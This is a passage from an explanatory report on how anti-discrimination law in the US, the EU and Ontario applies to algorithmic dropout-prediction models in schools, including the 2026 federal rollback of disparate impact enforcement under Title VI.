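The law firm Nixon Peabody's alert to colleges, *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), explains that the school had to justify its policy and show that no available alternative was less discriminatory. Under the Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual*, alternatives had to be specific and meet the school's objectives, but they could include measures that reduced the policy's effects.

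Suppose the invented school with 150 places had moved flagged students into a separate classroom instead of helping them. Model 1 would have wrongly flagged 25 percent of group B's future graduates and 6 percent of group A's. If group B were a racial minority, this difference would probably have been enough for step one. At step two, the school could have replied that even accurate scores produce such a gap when dropout rates differ, but it would also have had to show that the separate classroom served an educational goal. At step three, tutoring the students in their normal classes would have been an obvious alternative.

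If flagged students got tutoring, group B would have had a better case against Model 2, which underestimated the risk for group B students and gave them too few tutoring places. The school would have struggled to defend Model 2, since Model 1 reached more future dropouts with the same number of places.

Families could not take such arguments to federal court. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving tests, the Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, not under its disparate impact rules. A parent who suspected a disparate impact had to complain to the Office for Civil Rights and hope that it would act.

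### How the federal test disappeared

On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the attorney general to begin changing the Title VI rules.

The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules on 10 December. Those rules cover the programs it funds, so the Education Department's disparate impact rules still applied to schools. The Education Department announced the same change on 23 July 2026, and its final rule, *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), took effect the next day. The Office for Civil Rights no longer pursues Title VI complaints that rest only on a policy's unintended effects.

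The government has also withdrawn much of its advice to schools. In autumn 2026, the Education and Justice departments declared seven civil rights documents no longer enforceable (Walsh, 2026, *What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean*). The documents covered English learners, racial discrimination and harassment, and race-conscious admissions (The EDU Ledger, 2026, *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents*).

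On 3 December the Education Department announced that it was rescinding 118 guidance documents, which it called "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary" (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds ‘Outdated’ Guidance Docs*). One had told schools that Title VI allowed them to investigate racial disparities (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). The department now calls that document misleading. Rescinding it doesn't make such investigations illegal, but a district that wants to audit its dropout model by race has lost an official assurance that it may do so.

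Klein (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* that the withdrawn documents also include Biden-era guidance on AI bias. This appears to be the U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2024, which includes an example about dropout prediction. In the example, a high school buys software whose inputs include attendance, discipline, family structure and whether a student belongs to a racial or ethnic minority. The software puts red flags beside the names of many of the school's Black and Hispanic students on class rosters. An assistant principal excludes flagged students from college visits, believing the visits would waste their time.

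The Office for Civil Rights wrote that it would probably have reason to investigate if a parent complained. It treated the case as possible different treatment, not disparate impact. For different treatment, it asked whether the school had treated similar students differently by race, whether the school had a legitimate reason, and whether that reason was a pretext. The guidance never had the force of law, and neither its withdrawal nor the July rule changes Title VI's ban on different treatment, so a parent could still bring such a complaint.

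### The government's reasons and the critics' objections

The government mainly argues that Title VI has only ever prohibited intentional discrimination. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court called this reading of the statute "beyond dispute", but it assumed without deciding that agencies could write broader rules. The Department of Justice argues that agencies have had even less room to write such rules since 2024, when the Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that a statute has a single best meaning.

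The other main argument is that the old rules pushed schools into treating students differently by race. In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Education stated that demographic data alone could establish a violation, but the rules also gave schools a chance to justify their policies. Catherine Lhamon, who led the Office for Civil Rights under Presidents Obama and Biden, said that the office sometimes found no unjustified impact (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*). Still, a disparity alone could trigger an investigation, so some districts may have changed defensible policies to avoid one.

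Lhamon objects that intentional discrimination is harder to prove. Ray Li, a lawyer at the Legal Defense Fund who used to work in the Office for Civil Rights, told Walsh and Sawchuk that schools wrote their policies with the old rule in mind even when nobody was enforcing it. The Justice Department describes its enforcement since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". If Li is right, the loss to students could be larger than the small number of cases suggests, but it would be hard to measure.

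Sixty civil rights and education groups signed *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026), a joint statement from the National Center for Youth Law. They object that the department issued the rule without letting the public comment. The department relied on an exemption for rules about grants, loans and contracts. Nixon Peabody expected opponents to challenge this in court and advised colleges not to treat the new position as settled.

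*McClellan Letter to the Office of Civil Rights* (McClellan, 2026), written by a member of Congress who opposes the change, cites research showing that differences in behaviour don't fully explain why schools suspend Black students more often. A dropout model that raises Black students' risk scores because of unfair suspensions is the kind of neutral practice the old test could cover. A complaint to the Office for Civil Rights would now have to show intent to discriminate.

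### What counts as intentional discrimination

According to the Department of Justice, intentional discrimination means acting "because of", not merely "in spite of", the harm to a racial group. It doesn't require hostility. Suppose an audit shows that a district's model ranks Black students too low for tutoring. If the district keeps the model because a replacement would cost too much, it is probably acting in spite of the harm. If it keeps the model so that white students get more tutoring places, it is acting because of the harm and breaks the law, even though the model doesn't use race.

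Audit results can still be used as evidence. The Justice Department acknowledges that data on unequal outcomes can help prove intent to discriminate, and it still tells recipients of federal funds, in its rules, to have racial data available. The Education Department has kept a similar rule. The law firm Nixon Peabody advises colleges that such data can also be their best defence, if it shows that they applied neutral criteria consistently.

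Courts apply strict scrutiny when a school's model uses race as an input, because the model then treats otherwise identical students of different races differently by design. The school must show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest, which in practice means showing that race-neutral methods would not work. Private colleges that accept federal money face the same standard under Title VI.

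In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina under this standard. It objected that the universities used race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and sorted people into imprecise racial categories. Each objection could apply to a risk score. For example, when a support program has few places, a student who moves up the list because of race takes a place from someone else. Wisconsin's model and most of the Navigate models in The Markup's investigation used race, so similar systems could face legal challenges.

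A college could reply that it uses race only to reduce bias in the scores, as adding race did in Virginia's course model. This is a better argument than a general appeal to diversity, but the college would still have to explain why it couldn't get the same result by collecting more information about new students. It would also need separate evidence for each model, since adding race did not help Virginia's degree model.

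The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit that works on digital rights, argues that a school can't justify using race in a system that shows no benefit. Under strict scrutiny, the school must prove that its use of race is justified, so uncertain evidence, like the Berkeley team's estimate for Wisconsin's red label, weakens the school's case. Even clear evidence that the label helped students would not have justified using race, because the same system might have worked as well without using race.

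### When correcting a gap is also a legal risk

Under these rules, a school may measure its model's errors by race, but the most direct ways to correct a gap can be legally risky because they involve treating students differently by race. The table shows the likely risk of different responses under federal law. These ratings are inferences, because the leading rulings concern admissions.

| Response to a racial gap | Does a student's race affect who gets help? | Likely legal risk |
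|---|---|---|
| Measure errors by race | No | Low |
| Add places, or collect better data on all new students | No | Low |
| Reserve places for low-income students | No | Low, unless income is a stand-in for race |
| Choose the race-blind model with the smaller gap | Not directly | Uncertain |
| Use race as an input, or recalibrate scores by race | Yes | High |
| Set separate cut-offs or reserve places by race | Yes | Highest |

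Recalibrating scores by race is meant to treat students at equal risk alike, but courts apply strict scrutiny whenever a school classifies students by race, whatever its motive. A court might therefore judge recalibration almost as strictly as separate cut-offs.

The legality of choosing between two race-blind models is harder to assess. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school that reserved places for top students from every middle school. The school board had wanted a more diverse intake, but the policy itself didn't use applicants' race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. By the appeals court's reasoning, a district could probably prefer a model whose errors are less unequal across racial groups, especially if it also finds more future dropouts.

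The current administration takes a stricter view. Under Justice Department guidance from July 2025, institutions could lose federal funding for using protected traits to select people for programs, according to United Educators, an insurer of schools and colleges. The department also warns against neutral criteria chosen as a substitute for race, such as targeting areas mainly because of who lives there. A state that sends extra money to schools with many dropouts would therefore be safer documenting the schools' graduation rates than their racial make-up.

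In summer 2026 the Education Department told schools in a letter that they may not consider race when writing discipline policies, even if they suspend one racial group more often (Ma, 2026, *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools*). The letter did not concern tutoring, but a district that adjusts its risk scores to offset unequal suspensions could face the same objection. The Daily Herald reported that the department has shrunk its Office for Civil Rights and prioritized complaints that racial equity policies discriminate against white students. A school may therefore be more likely to face a federal investigation if it corrects a racial gap than if it does not.

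The administration's views are not always the law. In April 2025 the Education Department demanded that state education agencies certify compliance with its interpretation of Title VI, but federal courts blocked the demand that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Education Department's DEI Certification Requirement for Schools* (2026) describes the dispute.

### Sex, disability, income and state law

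Title IX prohibits sex discrimination in federally funded education, and the Constitution also limits when public schools may treat students differently by sex. Courts require a very persuasive reason for doing so, though the standard is less strict than for race. A public college that used a lower cut-off for women because its model missed more of those who went on to drop out would need good evidence that the adjustment was necessary.

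Disability law may require schools to change their usual practices so that students with disabilities have an equal opportunity to learn. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 applies to schools that get federal money, and Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local governments, including public schools. If a prediction system flags a student who missed 15 days for treatment of a chronic illness, the flag may be useful if it leads to help catching up, but it could violate Section 504 if it automatically leads to punishment.

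Support can harm students if they can't refuse it, as an example in the withdrawn AI guidance shows. In the example, software estimates students' mental well-being from how often they leave class. It flags pregnant and menstruating students and students with digestive disabilities, who need the toilet more often. The school takes them out of lessons for compulsory meetings with a counsellor, and they miss substantial learning time. The Office for Civil Rights considered this a possible violation of laws against sex and disability discrimination.

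Federal civil rights law doesn't treat low income or being the first in the family to attend college as protected traits, so colleges can generally use them as model inputs, set separate cut-offs for students who have them, or reserve places for those students. These measures could reach many minority students, but not a middle-income Black student whose risk the model underestimates.

Some states still prohibit unjustified disparate impact. Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where schools may have continuing duties. Illinois passed a law in 2003 that lets people sue state and local public bodies over practices with discriminatory effects, which *Sandoval* had stopped them from doing under Title VI. The day the federal rule changed, the California legal group Public Advocates called on its state to strengthen its own protections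 (*U.S. DEPARTMENT OF EDUCATION GUTS CIVIL RIGHTS PROTECTIONS FOR STUDENTS*, 2026). Two districts in different states could therefore face different legal risks even with the same software and error rates. But state law can't authorise a correction that federal law forbids.

### Claims by students in combined groups

American courts have been inconsistent about discrimination against people who belong to several groups. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired almost no Black women before 1964, so Black women were among the first to lose their jobs. A federal court refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex into a single claim. Crenshaw discussed the case when she introduced the term "intersectionality". But in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court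 held that an employer could be liable for discriminating against Black women even if it treated Black men and white women fairly.

Both cases concerned employment, where one statute covers race and sex. In education, race falls under Title VI, sex under Title IX and disability mainly under Section 504. The AI guidance had a section on discrimination with "multiple bases", but it applied each law separately. In one example, software recommended separate classrooms for Black students with disabilities more often than for white students with similar needs. The guidance identified possible different treatment by race and a possible failure to meet the needs of students with disabilities, but it did not describe a separate claim for Black students with disabilities as a group.

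A Black girl could file complaints under both Title VI and Title IX, but neither would reveal a gap that appears only when race and sex are considered together. Since July 2026, a federal Title VI case has also required evidence of intent, so even a clear gap for Black girls would not be enough on its own.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on developers and users of high-risk software whether or not anyone has shown that it discriminates. It classes four uses in education as high-risk:

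- deciding who gets into an institution or assigning students to one;
- evaluating what students have learned, including to steer their learning;
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access;
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The list does not name dropout prediction, so whether it covers a system depends on what the system does. If a school uses a risk score to move students to a lower track, the third category probably applies. If software evaluates students' progress and assigns extra lessons, the second may apply. A score based on enrolment records that only prompts an adviser to call might fall outside the list. The Act exempts some systems with minor roles, but not those that profile people, so this exemption wouldn't cover a listed use that depends on individual risk scores.

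Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Schools must assign trained staff to that oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public institutions must also assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. None of these duties sets a maximum gap in error rates, so a college could comply and still miss more dropouts in one group than in another.

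The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those for education to 2 December 2027, which gives colleges 16 more months to prepare.

The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, including ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough, subject to strict safeguards. This makes it easier to test a model for bias but doesn't give colleges general permission to set different cut-offs for different ethnic groups. A separate EU directive from 2000 prohibits indirect racial discrimination in education, a concept similar to disparate impact. A practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is allowed only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

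European law also has difficulty with combined groups. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), a retired lecturer argued that pension rules discriminated against him based on the combination of his age and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice held that the rules could not be discriminatory on the combined grounds under the employment directive if they were not discriminatory on either ground alone.

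### Ontario's human rights law

Ontario, where McConvey and colleagues carried out their audit, gives colleges more freedom to correct a gap. Its Human Rights Code prohibits neutral requirements that disadvantage a protected group unless the requirements are reasonable and genuine. It also allows special programs designed to relieve hardship or help disadvantaged groups achieve equal opportunity. An Ontario college that found its system was failing to identify students from a racial group who would later drop out could propose a support program for that group, but it would need evidence of the disadvantage. The college in the audit had no data on race, so it would have to collect some first.
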